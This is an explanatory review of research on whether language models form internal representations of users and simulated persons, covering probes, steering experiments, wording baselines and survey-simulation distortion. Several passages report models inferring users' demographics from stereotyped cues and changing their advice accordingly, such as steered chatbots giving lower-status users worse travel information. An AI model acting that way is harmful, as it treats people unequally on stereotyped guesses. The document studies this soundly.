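# Do language models build internal models of individual people that distort simulated social behaviour?

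## What a user model is, and how condensing a person could distort a simulation

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a small piece of text) is, and writes by picking one token at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. A chatbot's answer can depend on who seems to be typing. For example, a user who seems to be a child may get a simpler explanation than one who seems to be a doctor. A *user model* is the information about the user that the language model holds internally while it processes the conversation.

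Social scientists and market researchers also use the same language models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, have the model answer questions as that person, and treat the answers as survey data. In both uses, the model may condense a person into a small internal summary (roughly how old, rich, conservative and anxious they are) and produce everything else from it. If so, simulated people could be more uniform, more stereotyped or more consistent than real ones.

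### How a language model plays a person

The practice goes back to two papers from 2022. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote short first-person backstories for real respondents to large US surveys. One begins "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican", and goes on to give race, sex, income and age. In their study of elections, the text ended with "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name as the next words. They called the resulting set of simulated people a silicon sample.

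The backstories also let the researchers weight GPT-3's answers to match the real population. If V is a vote and B is a backstory, the estimated vote share is P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories. GPT-3 supplies P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a backstory, and the real survey supplies P(B), the frequency of each kind of person. A group therefore doesn't get more weight just because it wrote more of the training text. The estimate still depends on P(V | B) being right. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 answer one survey question from a person's answers to eleven others, they expected the overall distributions to match, but explicitly did not evaluate whether each simulated person matched the real one.

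At about the same time, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) simulated experiments rather than surveys in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. Their simulated participants differed only in surname and title (Mr, Ms or Mx). The prompts read like a third-person record. In one, for example, a Ms. Olson had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and the model filled in her judgement. They ran the same record under many names to get a sample of participants. They use *distortion* to mean a systematic difference between simulated and human behaviour, and the word has that meaning from here on.

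Today's *persona prompt*, the text that tells a model whom to play, more often addresses the model directly. For example, Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, use "You are a 45-year-old White man" and add a party and an ideology. For each question, they draw one answer from the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options. They then pool the answers of many personas into a *simulated public*, each member of which is a *simulated respondent*. Other researchers put much more into the prompt, up to the transcript of a one- or two-hour interview. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) single out this approach as promising in *Position*.

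The usual pipeline treats each call to the model as one random draw from the answers that people matching the persona would give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes this approach but disputes that such models can sample this way. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of the choices researchers make: the model, the setting for randomness or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the way of sampling answers on a scale. Companies still sell synthetic respondents for opinion estimates and market research, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) reports that the industry body Esomar issued guidance for buyers in 2025.

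### The person the model talks to and the person it plays

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) named the user model in *The System Model and the User Model*. Their example is in Portuguese, in which speakers usually have to choose a grammatical gender for the person they are addressing. When a user asked for help with clothes for a formal event, ChatGPT addressed her in the masculine, then switched to the feminine after she mentioned a dress. They guessed that an internal "gender" feature had flipped. They also acknowledged that the switch proves little, because any language model that can use enough of the preceding text should behave this way, even one that only tabulates word statistics. At the time, they had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system.

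They also made a distinction that later discussions often blur. In their scheme, information about the user belongs to the User Model, while whether the system is currently simulating a character in a book belongs to the System Model, the network's model of itself. The *representation of the simulated person*, meaning the information in a language model about someone it has to play, therefore falls under the System Model rather than the User Model. Much of the direct evidence about internal summaries concerns users, while the worry about distorted surveys concerns people being played, so there is a question of whether the evidence applies to them.

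Findings about how a model represents its user can't be assumed to apply to a person it plays without further testing. A model should use a user's traits to suit its answer to a listener, but a played person's traits to work out what that person would say. For example, a chatbot that has inferred that its user is a child should simplify its explanation of tides, whereas a model playing a child should get the tides wrong. A chatbot also usually has to infer a user's age or education from hints, while a persona prompt tends to state them outright, so there may be nothing to infer.

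Some findings from inside language models are consistent with this. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes distinct internal representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the emotion on the current speaker's turn and the emotion on the other speaker's turn. This is suggestive at best, because emotions are different from attributes such as age or party loyalty. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares a small Google model in its default role as assistant, in an assigned role (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot, a dog) and as a writer of stories. The assigned roles kept a core of internal features associated with the assistant, which the story characters lacked. A person the model plays may therefore keep some features of the assistant that a user model lacks.

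The two can also overlap. Anthis and colleagues point out that developers reward chatbots for text that people rate highly. When a prompt mentions a 40-year-old Hispanic man, the model may then infer what a *user* of that description would like to read, and fall back on the most typical member of the group. In that case, the persona prompt would act through the user model. Sometimes the person being simulated is also a chatbot user, as in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026). How much the two representations overlap has to be tested, and may well differ between models.

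### Tools for looking inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies the chatbot model LLaMa2Chat-13B, in which each list has 5,120 entries. Whatever the model has computed about a person by some point in the text must be somewhere in its activations, but nobody has labelled the entries.

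A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. The probes of Chen and colleagues multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the products and convert the sum to a probability: p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩), where x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One probe might give the probability that the user is an adolescent. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they did not use to train it.

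*Steering* changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activations x with x + N·v, where v is a direction in activation space (such as a probe's weights) and N sets the size of the change. If adding an "adolescent" direction makes the model's advice sound like advice for adolescents, that direction has some causal influence on the output.

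The kind of model researchers look inside also matters. Developers first train a *base model* only to continue text, then train it further to act as an assistant, which produces an *instruction-tuned model*. Argyle and colleagues describe and use GPT-3 as a model that continues text. Their backstories have a narrator but no user, so a user model in the strict sense could not have shaped GPT-3's answers. A persona prompt for a present-day chatbot involves the researcher who types it, the assistant, and the person the assistant has to play.

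### Readable, used, distorting

The suspicion that internal summaries of people spoil simulations bundles together three claims, and each could hold while the next fails.

One claim is that a summary is *readable*, meaning that a probe can recover a person's attributes from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the model has inferred nothing, because the text itself may give the attribute away, as the dress did. A classifier trained only on the words might do just as well. Its accuracy is the *wording floor*, and only probe accuracy above that floor suggests that the model has inferred something. Even then, later layers may ignore the information the probe recovers.

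Another claim is that the model *uses* the summary. Testing this requires intervening on the summary, not just reading it, and checking that the output changes in the way the attribute predicts, because a strong enough intervention will change almost any output. Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes at different points in the text, and the set that read users' attributes slightly better was worse for steering. The direction that best reveals an attribute may therefore not be the one the model uses.

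The last claim is that using the summary *distorts* the simulation, and examining the model's internals cannot establish this without data from real people. A model could answer from a compact summary and still reproduce human answers accurately, if people really were that simple. Researchers therefore need human answers to the same questions, and they have to compare more than averages. They also need to compare how strongly answers to different questions correlate, how much people who share a label differ from one another (*within-group variance*), and whether the same person gives the same answer twice. This comparison can reveal a distortion but not its cause, since assistant training or a persona prompt with little detail might produce the same pattern. To show that the summary causes the distortion, researchers have to change the summary and measure whether the distortion changes.

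### What an answer consists of

Which departures from human answers count as distortion? Some of the variation in a survey is plain error, and losing it may do no harm. Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, traditionally writes an observed answer as X = T + E, a true score plus an error. Suchecki and Florès recall this formula and propose a different split for simulations, into a component that the persona predicts and an individual component that it does not. The trouble with their individual component is that it contains both a person's settled peculiarities and the accidents of the moment. Separating these gives three parts:

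answer = shared part + individual part + noise

The *shared part* is what a person's answers to many questions have in common, such as general conservatism. The *individual part* is also stable, but it is specific to one person's answer to one question. For example, a strong Republican who favours climate spending because she farms on a flood plain will still favour it if asked again next month. *Noise* is the part of an answer that would be different next month, because of inattention or a misread word, for instance.

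Now suppose, purely for illustration, that across a population the shared part has a variance of 0.30, the individual part 0.45 and the noise 0.25, with the three parts unrelated to one another. The total is 1. Two different questions have only the shared part in common, so the answers to them correlate at 0.30 / 1 = 0.30. The same question on two occasions has both stable parts in common, so the answers correlate at (0.30 + 0.45) / 1 = 0.75. That second figure is the *test-retest reliability*. Bang and colleagues compute it for simulated respondents in the same way, as the variance between persons divided by the total variance. (For humans they treat the measured value as a lower bound, because some people really do change their minds between two surveys.)

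The table removes or replaces one part at a time.

| What the answers contain | Shared | Individual | Noise | Correlation between two questions | Retest reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts, as in people | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| No noise | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| No noise, half the individual part | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Shared part only | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
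| Noise in place of the individual part | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Without noise, the correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40, although nobody's opinions have changed. A researcher studying how attitudes relate to each other might prefer this cleaner measurement, but someone forecasting the results of an actual poll would not. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer this benign interpretation of what they call *structural amplification*, in which simulated correlations follow the human pattern but are stronger. However, removing noise cannot raise the correlation above 0.40, so it cannot explain a larger increase.

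If the individual part is removed too, the correlation is 0.30 / 0.30 = 1. Every answer now follows from the shared part, so the farmer on the flood plain opposes climate spending like everyone else with her general outlook. The simulation has now lost something true about people, as one would expect if a model condensed each person into a few broad traits and answered from those.

Correlations alone will not always reveal the distortion. In the last row, noise replaces the individual part, and the correlation returns to the human value of 0.30. Only the retest reliability, which is 0.30 compared with 0.75 for people, shows that these respondents have no stable individual part. This can happen even when the model draws answers from exactly the right distribution. If the persona fixes the shared part and the model draws each answer separately, the individual part changes at random from one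 answer to the next. Bang and colleagues therefore argue that differences between simulated people must be stable, and they find that common ways of adding diversity mostly add randomness.

A correlation above the noise-free limit can have different causes. With the noise removed and the individual part intact, doubling the shared part to 0.60 gives a correlation of 0.60 / 1.05 = 0.57. Halving the individual part instead gives the same result. The correlations therefore can't distinguish exaggerated differences in general outlook from reduced personal differences. The spread of the answers can, because the total variance is 1.05 in the first case and 0.525 in the second. Real surveys are more complicated because they have several shared parts, which affect some questions more than others, and the parts may be related.

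How much it matters that a simulation leaves out individual differences depends on its purpose. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, note that Schelling's classic model of segregation produces divided neighbourhoods even when all residents have the same preferences, and that uniform agents may be enough for questions about averages. They often may not be enough for questions about how opinions spread or coalitions form.

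If a simulation misses what is individual about a person, that alone doesn't show that the model condensed them either. Suppose the prompt gives the farmer's age, sex, race, education, party and ideology, but doesn't mention the flood plain. A model that gives the expected answer for that profile will miss her view on climate spending, however rich its internal representation is. Suchecki and Florès describe their simulated respondents as answering in roughly this way. Internal condensing becomes the most natural explanation only when the prompt does mention the flood plain, in a past answer or an interview, and the simulated farmer still answers like a typical Republican.

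## Reading user attributes from a chatbot's activations

The claim that a chatbot keeps a readable profile of its user comes largely from one experiment. Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, who had proposed the user model a year earlier, looked for one inside LLaMa2Chat-13B. Their probes for four attributes (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status) reached accuracies between 0.91 and 0.98. They also built a dashboard that shows users the chatbot's current model of them. How to interpret the accuracies depends heavily on the conversations used to train and test the probes.

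### Probes trained on role-played users

To train a probe, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They found no suitable collection of human conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write both sides. In one prompt, they requested a conversation between an AI assistant and a male user and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." Some prompts for age and education let the imagined user mention an age or a diploma directly. The models produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns, each displaying one attribute. Of these, 4,000 cover age (child, adolescent, adult, older adult), 2,400 gender, 4,500 education (some schooling, high school, college and beyond) and 3,000 socioeconomic status (lower, middle, upper).

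GPT-4 guessed the attribute from each conversation as a quality check. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. There is no figure for education because GPT-4 could identify it only when the user stated it. Chen and colleagues took the high agreement as a sign of good data, but it also means that a competent reader can usually infer the attribute from the text.

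The researchers trained two kinds of probe on the chatbot's activations. For the *reading probes*, they appended a sentence in the assistant's voice, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and used the activations at its last token, where the model is about to name a gender. For the *control probes*, they used the activations at the last token of the user's message, where the model is about to respond. They trained separate probes for each layer on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%. In the best layers, the reading probes scored 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. The control probes scored 0.96, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95 respectively.

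The probes' accuracy generally rises from the early layers to the later ones. Chen and colleagues took this as evidence that the probes pick up more than the words of the conversation, but the evidence seems weak. In the earliest layers, the activations at the last token mostly reflect that token, and the model still has to carry information there from the rest of the conversation. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the model carried over only traces of telltale words.

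Asking the chatbot works much worse than probing it. When the user asked, LLaMa2Chat named the right gender only 10% of the time, mainly because it declined to guess in 88% of the conversations. When the researchers made it start its reply with "I think the gender of this user is" and a list of options, it was right 86% of the time. In one example they examined layer by layer, the middle layers already pointed to the right gender, and the last two layers replaced it with a refusal. So a chatbot that refuses to guess may still have the information.

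### What changed when the researchers steered the user model

Chen and colleagues also used their probes' weights as steering directions. They wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question they generated two answers, pushing the activations towards one group for the first and a contrasting group for the second, such as adolescents and older adults. They added the direction in layers 20 to 29, with a strength of N = 8, throughout each answer. They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its group.

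With the control directions, it matched the pairs correctly for 100% of the age questions, 93% of the gender questions, 100% of the education questions and 97% of the socioeconomic status questions. With the reading directions, it scored 90%, 80%, 87% and 93% respectively. Random guessing would score 50%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control directions work better because they come from the point where the model is preparing to handle various requests, whereas the reading directions come from the single task of naming an attribute.

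Some of the changes affected the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. When they set education to "some schooling", it explained supply and demand using toys and emoji. A participant in their user study asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then moved the status control towards low and received an eight-day itinerary.

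Word counts in the prompt can't explain these results, since the question stayed the same while the answer changed, so the directions have some causal influence on what the model writes. It is less clear what the directions represent. They come from role-played text, so an "adolescent" direction may include the slang of an imagined teenager as well as age. GPT-4 also only had to sort two answers that the researchers had steered in opposite directions. This doesn't establish that the unsteered model's activations move along the same direction when a real adolescent types, which is a question for the later steering studies.

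### How much the words alone reveal

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured the wording floor for these same conversations by training a simple linear classifier on 80% of them and using it to predict the attribute in the rest. The classifier uses counts of single words, word pairs, and strings of two to four characters, with less weight on those found in most conversations. The table compares its accuracy with that of the original probes.

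| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Word and character counts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Counts from the user's turns only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Counts, trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations | 0.93 | 0.77 | no data | 0.97 |
| Counts, trained on GPT-3.5 and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations | 0.88 | 0.76 | no data | 0.90 |
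| Always guessing the most common category | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Counting words predicts user attributes about as well as probing the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model. Every reading probe scores within the 95% confidence interval of the word-count baseline, and every control probe scores below the baseline. Word counts from the user's turns alone do equally well, so the cues are in what the imagined user wrote, and the assistant's replies add nothing.

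Garg also proposes a way to express how far a probe gets above the floor. Let T be the attribute, O a restricted description of the input (here, the counts) and I the full input. For a numerical target, the floor is

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

which is the share of the variation in T that the best possible prediction from O would explain. The ceiling is the same expression with I in place of O. The difference between them is the *headroom*, the range in which a probe can show that a model adds something to O. A probe with score R then recovers this share of the headroom:

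U = (R − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For categories such as gender, U uses accuracy instead of explained variation. Nobody can estimate the ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1, the highest possible value. For the gender reading probe, U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25, or 0.27 with Garg's unrounded figures. The probe therefore closes about a quarter of the gap between the counts' accuracy and the ceiling.

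That quarter is very sensitive to the estimate of the gender floor, whose confidence interval runs from 0.89 to 0.94. U would be 0.05 / 0.11 = 0.45 with a floor of 0.89, and 0 with a floor of 0.94. For the education reading probe, U is even negative, at −0.24. With so little room above the floor, a difference of one or two percentage points changes U substantially, so Garg prefers to compare the raw accuracies here.

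Some probes do well under this method. Garg applied it to earlier probes that predict the coordinates of places around the world from a Llama-2 model's activations. The spelling of the place names alone explains 61% of the variation, but the probes explain 88% to 91%, so they recover at least 70% of the headroom. The user-attribute probes do badly because the text of their conversations contains the answer.

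The floor falls to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status when the classifier is trained on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat. (The released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations about education.) Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the writing style of the model that generated the text. This fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat conversations does better, at 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, that classifier reaches only 0.77, so the gender of those users seems to be harder to tell from their words whichever model generated the training examples.

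These lower baselines allow a more informative test. If a probe trained on GPT-3.5 conversations still identified gender in the Llama-2-Chat conversations with 0.94 accuracy, it would beat the counts by 18 percentage points. Chen and colleagues mixed the two sources in both training and testing, so they did not run this test.

Garg states that the published accuracies cannot establish whether the chatbot has a user model, and that testing for one would require conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

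### Two small tests on real people

Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on text by real people. They took 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was on record and gave the chatbot five comments from each. Without retraining, the reading probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on men and on women) of 0.85, and the control probe reached 0.70. This is better evidence than the headline figures because the probes had been trained only on role-played conversations. But Garg's floors cover only those conversations. The natural comparison would be a word counter trained on them and applied to the Reddit comments. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 0.85 is explained by vocabulary.

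In the other test, a user study, 19 people chatted with the instrumented model, and after six turns the dashboard was right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. Always guessing "adult woman with a college education" would have done better, averaging at least 82%, because all 19 had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women.

A male participant in the study kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the reading was wrong about the person but matched the chatbot's behaviour. These cases are a hint that the probes track something the model uses, although in his case the request for outfit advice could have produced both the reading and the dress suggestions.

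### Stated identity against stereotyped cues

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, make a related criticism of the role-played conversations. They argue that attributes enter these conversations mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote them, so the effect of stereotypes can't be isolated. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. A simulated user opens either with a plain greeting or by stating an attribute, such as being 16 years old. Over the next six rounds, the user mentions foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of some group, like miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The researchers ran the conversations on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

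They trained their probes on the opening messages only, with "no information" as an extra category, and then applied them after one, three and six further rounds. This avoids much of the wording problem. Miso soup doesn't appear in the openings, so a word counter trained on them couldn't connect it with any group. If the probe's reading shifts towards "Asian" after miso soup is mentioned, the connection presumably comes from the model.

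In Gemma, the probe labelled the user "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4% of neutral ones. In Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6% by the end of the conversation. When asked directly about the user's demographics, however, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama's story about the user at a festival of their own culture featured Korean street food and K-pop.

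The probe alone can't show whether the model represents the *user* as Asian or the conversation has just made Asian things more prominent, because a mention of miso soup might move the activations in the same direction whoever likes it. The festival story suggests that the model does represent the user as Asian, and conversations about a friend's favourite foods would help to separate the two explanations. The probes also seem to become less reliable away from the openings they were trained on. In neutral conversations, the age readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", and some of Gemma's other readings became more random as the conversation went on.

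When the user does state an identity, probes keep detecting it more reliably in some models than in others. Over six neutral rounds, Llama's probes identified it more than 90% of the time for every attribute, while the accuracy of OLMo's probe for age fell to 67%. But Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested which age group was each model's least surprising ending to the sentence "I think the age of this user is". In all three models, the stated group still came first in about 90% of cases. So the drop in OLMo may be partly due to the probe failing to detect information the model still had.

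When users said they belonged to one group and then mentioned things typical of another, probes of Gemma's activations often indicated the stereotyped group instead of the stated one. For white users, non-binary users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe gave the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Llama was less affected, but its probes still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. A persona prompt that names a group and then adds atypical details resembles these conversations, except that the model has to play the person rather than respond to them.

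Steering could undo the override. Pushing the activations towards the stated group made that group the least surprising one in more than 77% of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. If the push was too strong, the answer collapsed into the name of the group. Pushing towards "no information" mostly failed to remove the model's assumption, and answers to the indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe's "no information" direction may only capture what a plain greeting looks like.

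### Conversations with real users

Templates show what a model can infer from text full of stereotypes, but ordinary conversations contain far fewer of them. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of real conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset supplied 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States.

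They switched off step-by-step reasoning in Kimi K2.6, which they describe as a frontier reasoning model, and asked it to guess seven attributes from each PRISM conversation. It answered for 7,481 conversations. The table gives its micro-averaged F1 score, which for a task like this is the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group | Guessing at random |
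|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 | 33.3 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 | 50.0 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 | 33.3 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 | 25.0 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 | 25.0 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 | 25.0 |

Gender and English proficiency were the only attributes on which Kimi did better than always guessing the most common group. It guessed common groups too often and never guessed that a user was 55 or older. Letting it reason first might have helped, but its guesses about education were no better than chance.

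Since models don't always say what their activations contain, the researchers also trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. In some of the later layers, these beat both random and majority guessing for nearly every attribute, with education in PRISM the exception. The scores were low all the same. The best macro F1, which gives rare groups the same weight as common ones, was around 0.4 with all categories included. With two equally large groups, often from opposite ends of the scale (such as people aged 18 to 24 and people over 54), it was around 0.7, where random guessing gives about 0.5. (These figures aren't comparable with Kimi's, which weight every conversation equally.)

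That is far below 0.98, but it doesn't show that the models are bad at inferring who they are talking to. A real conversation about credit card debt may contain no evidence of the user's religion, in which case no reader could infer it. In Garg's terms, this lowers the ceiling by an unknown amount. The floor is also missing, because the comparison was with guessing rather than with a word counter. A macro F1 of 0.7 could therefore be close to the best score possible on these conversations, or no better than a word counter would get.

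Word counts identify the gender of GPT-3.5's role-played users with 95% accuracy. Given the low scores, these users are probably far easier to classify than real ones, which is a reason not to assume that accuracies on role-played users hold for real users. This isn't evidence that models caricature people without such instructions, because GPT-3.5 was told to make the gender show.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then checked whether demographics explain the advice users get. They ended the conversations with questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics, and compared the answers. Where salary recommendations differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342 and was $883 at most. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than demographics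 did. For example, conversations about luxury travel tended to get higher salary recommendations, and those about job search lower ones.

Pairs of PRISM users from the same demographic group who discussed the same topic got salary recommendations from Gemma that were $1,483 apart on average. The average gap was $1,508 for pairs who differed only in group, $1,677 for pairs who differed only in topic, and $1,681 for pairs who differed in both. Group membership therefore made very little difference once topic was taken into account.

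The study concludes that demographic inference is unlikely to be the main mechanism behind these differences. This is convincing for users' actual demographics, but the study scores each inference against what users reported about themselves, so it measures whether the model's inferences are accurate, not whether the model makes them. If a model assumes that everyone who asks about luxury travel is rich, it will often be wrong, and its salary advice will then follow the topic rather than the user's income. The template experiments suggest that models make such assumptions, but the same pattern could arise if mentions of luxury make larger numbers more likely without the model inferring anything about the user. Distinguishing these explanations would require reading the user's inferred status from the model's activations in each conversation and checking whether that, rather than the user's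 actual status, predicts the advice.

### A demographic label is not a model of an individual

If the probes passed all the missing controls, what would we learn about whether the model condenses a person into a small summary?

Probes reveal little about whether a model reduces a user to a few attributes, because the probes themselves sort users into a few categories. An age probe with four categories returns one of four answers, however much information the model holds about the user. Chen and colleagues' categories allow 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 different profiles, so two users with the same profile get the same reading even if they have nothing else in common. The activations have plenty of room to encode other differences between them, and finding a label there doesn't show that those differences are missing.

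These experiments didn't test whether the model combines the four attributes into a single description of the user, which is what the term "user model" suggests. Each attribute had its own set of conversations, and the steering treated the attributes as independent. A model could hold separate cues about age and wealth without ever combining them.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent. A linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract at the token the researcher examines, given the available training examples. The $1,483 difference between users who share both a group and a topic suggests that something more specific about the conversation affects the model's answers. That could be information about the person, or just the conversation's phrasing and length.

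Decoding could reveal more about individuals if the probe predicted something on which people with the same label differ. For example, a study could take many users with the same age, gender, education and status, and try to predict from the activations a preference that none of them had mentioned, such as the farmer's support for climate spending. If the probe beat the wording floor, the activations would contain more than a label. To show that the model had *condensed* the person, the study would also need to show that a few directions in the activations predict the model's answers about that person as well as the full activations do. Questionnaires suit these tests better than chats because they supply many answers from each person.

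## Changing the user representation to see whether behaviour follows

Even if a probe outperformed a baseline that uses only the wording, it would not show whether the chatbot's answers depend on the information the probe detects. Researchers test this by editing the activations and checking whether the answers change.

### A readable signal with almost no effect

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, describe a case where steering a model's activations barely changed its answers. They studied the realization effect, in which people who have lost money tend to take more risk while the loss exists only on paper and less once they have paid it. They described gains and losses to Google's Gemma 3 4B, then asked for a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. They took the difference between the model's average activations for realized and paper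 outcomes as a direction, which also separated the two kinds of outcome in new prompts. They then steered along this direction on 648 prompts, with positive strengths pushing towards "realized".

| Strength | Mean change in wager (francs) | Mean change in risk preference | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 | 0 and 0 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 | 0 and 0 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 | 0 and 0 |
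| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 | 0 and 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 | 0 and 0 |

The average wager rose slightly whichever way the user representation was shifted. Risk preferences fall steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, but by less than a fifth of a point in total.

Without steering, prompts with a signal reading one standard deviation higher got wagers 84 francs larger. But the prompt had influenced both the reading and the wager. Once Walsh and Barkett controlled for the type of scenario and the amount at stake, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer significant.

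A null result like this is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since the model may use it in a form that this direction doesn't capture. The language models that Walsh and Barkett tested also didn't reproduce the human effect, so there may have been little effect for the direction to change.

### What a steering experiment has to rule out

Positive results also need a control, because any strong steering will alter the text. The usual control is steering by the same amount in a random direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a direction learned from correct and incorrect answers changed the results on 617 new questions by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction. This is a weak control, though, because most random directions probably don't represent anything in the model. A stricter control is to steer along the direction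 for another attribute. If making the user "older" changes salary advice as much as making the user "richer", the effect isn't specific to wealth.

Larger pushes should also have larger effects, and reversing the push should reverse the effect. Comparing the size of a push with natural differences makes its effect easier to interpret. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which changes the language a model writes in, replaces the activations x with x + α·Δ·v, where v is the direction and Δ is the average distance along it between texts in the two languages. At α = 1, the push is as large as the natural difference, and the experiments go up to α = 30. For user attributes, we could learn something about ordinary conversations from an effect at α = 1, but an effect that appears only at α = 20 might just be the model's reaction to activations it never normally has.

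To measure collateral damage, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare the model's next-token probabilities after neutral sentences with and without the push:

K = average over neutral sentences x of KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x))

Here p₀ and p_T are the probabilities without and with the push, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Comparing directions at the same K prevents one from appearing more effective just because it disturbs the model more. But a push that has little effect on neutral text may still disrupt the task. Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two whole numbers, and at a strength of −50, 222 of 648 responses broke that format.

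At equal side effects, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for changing it. They compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between two groups' average activations, Σ describes how much activations vary within a group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects for the variation within groups, which helps to tell the groups apart. A very large λ leaves just Δμ. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering worked best nearer the Δμ end. Similarly, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that probes pick up directions with little influence on later layers, and that removing these improves steering substantially while barely affecting detection.

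This fits the dashboard study. Its control probes steered the chatbot best, even though their share of the headroom by Garg's measure was negative, between −0.09 and −1.17.

Steering shows that a direction *can* change the output. To test whether the model normally relies on that direction, researchers can remove it by giving every text the same value along it. If a model treats men and women differently because of a gender direction, removing that direction should make its answers to them more alike. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), a study of language models that recommend products or media, removing it made the recommendations less alike. The study suggests that the removal destabilized the recommendations, but gender information may instead have remained elsewhere. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* finds that information about users occupies small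 groups of directions rather than a single one.

### Steering a user compared with describing one

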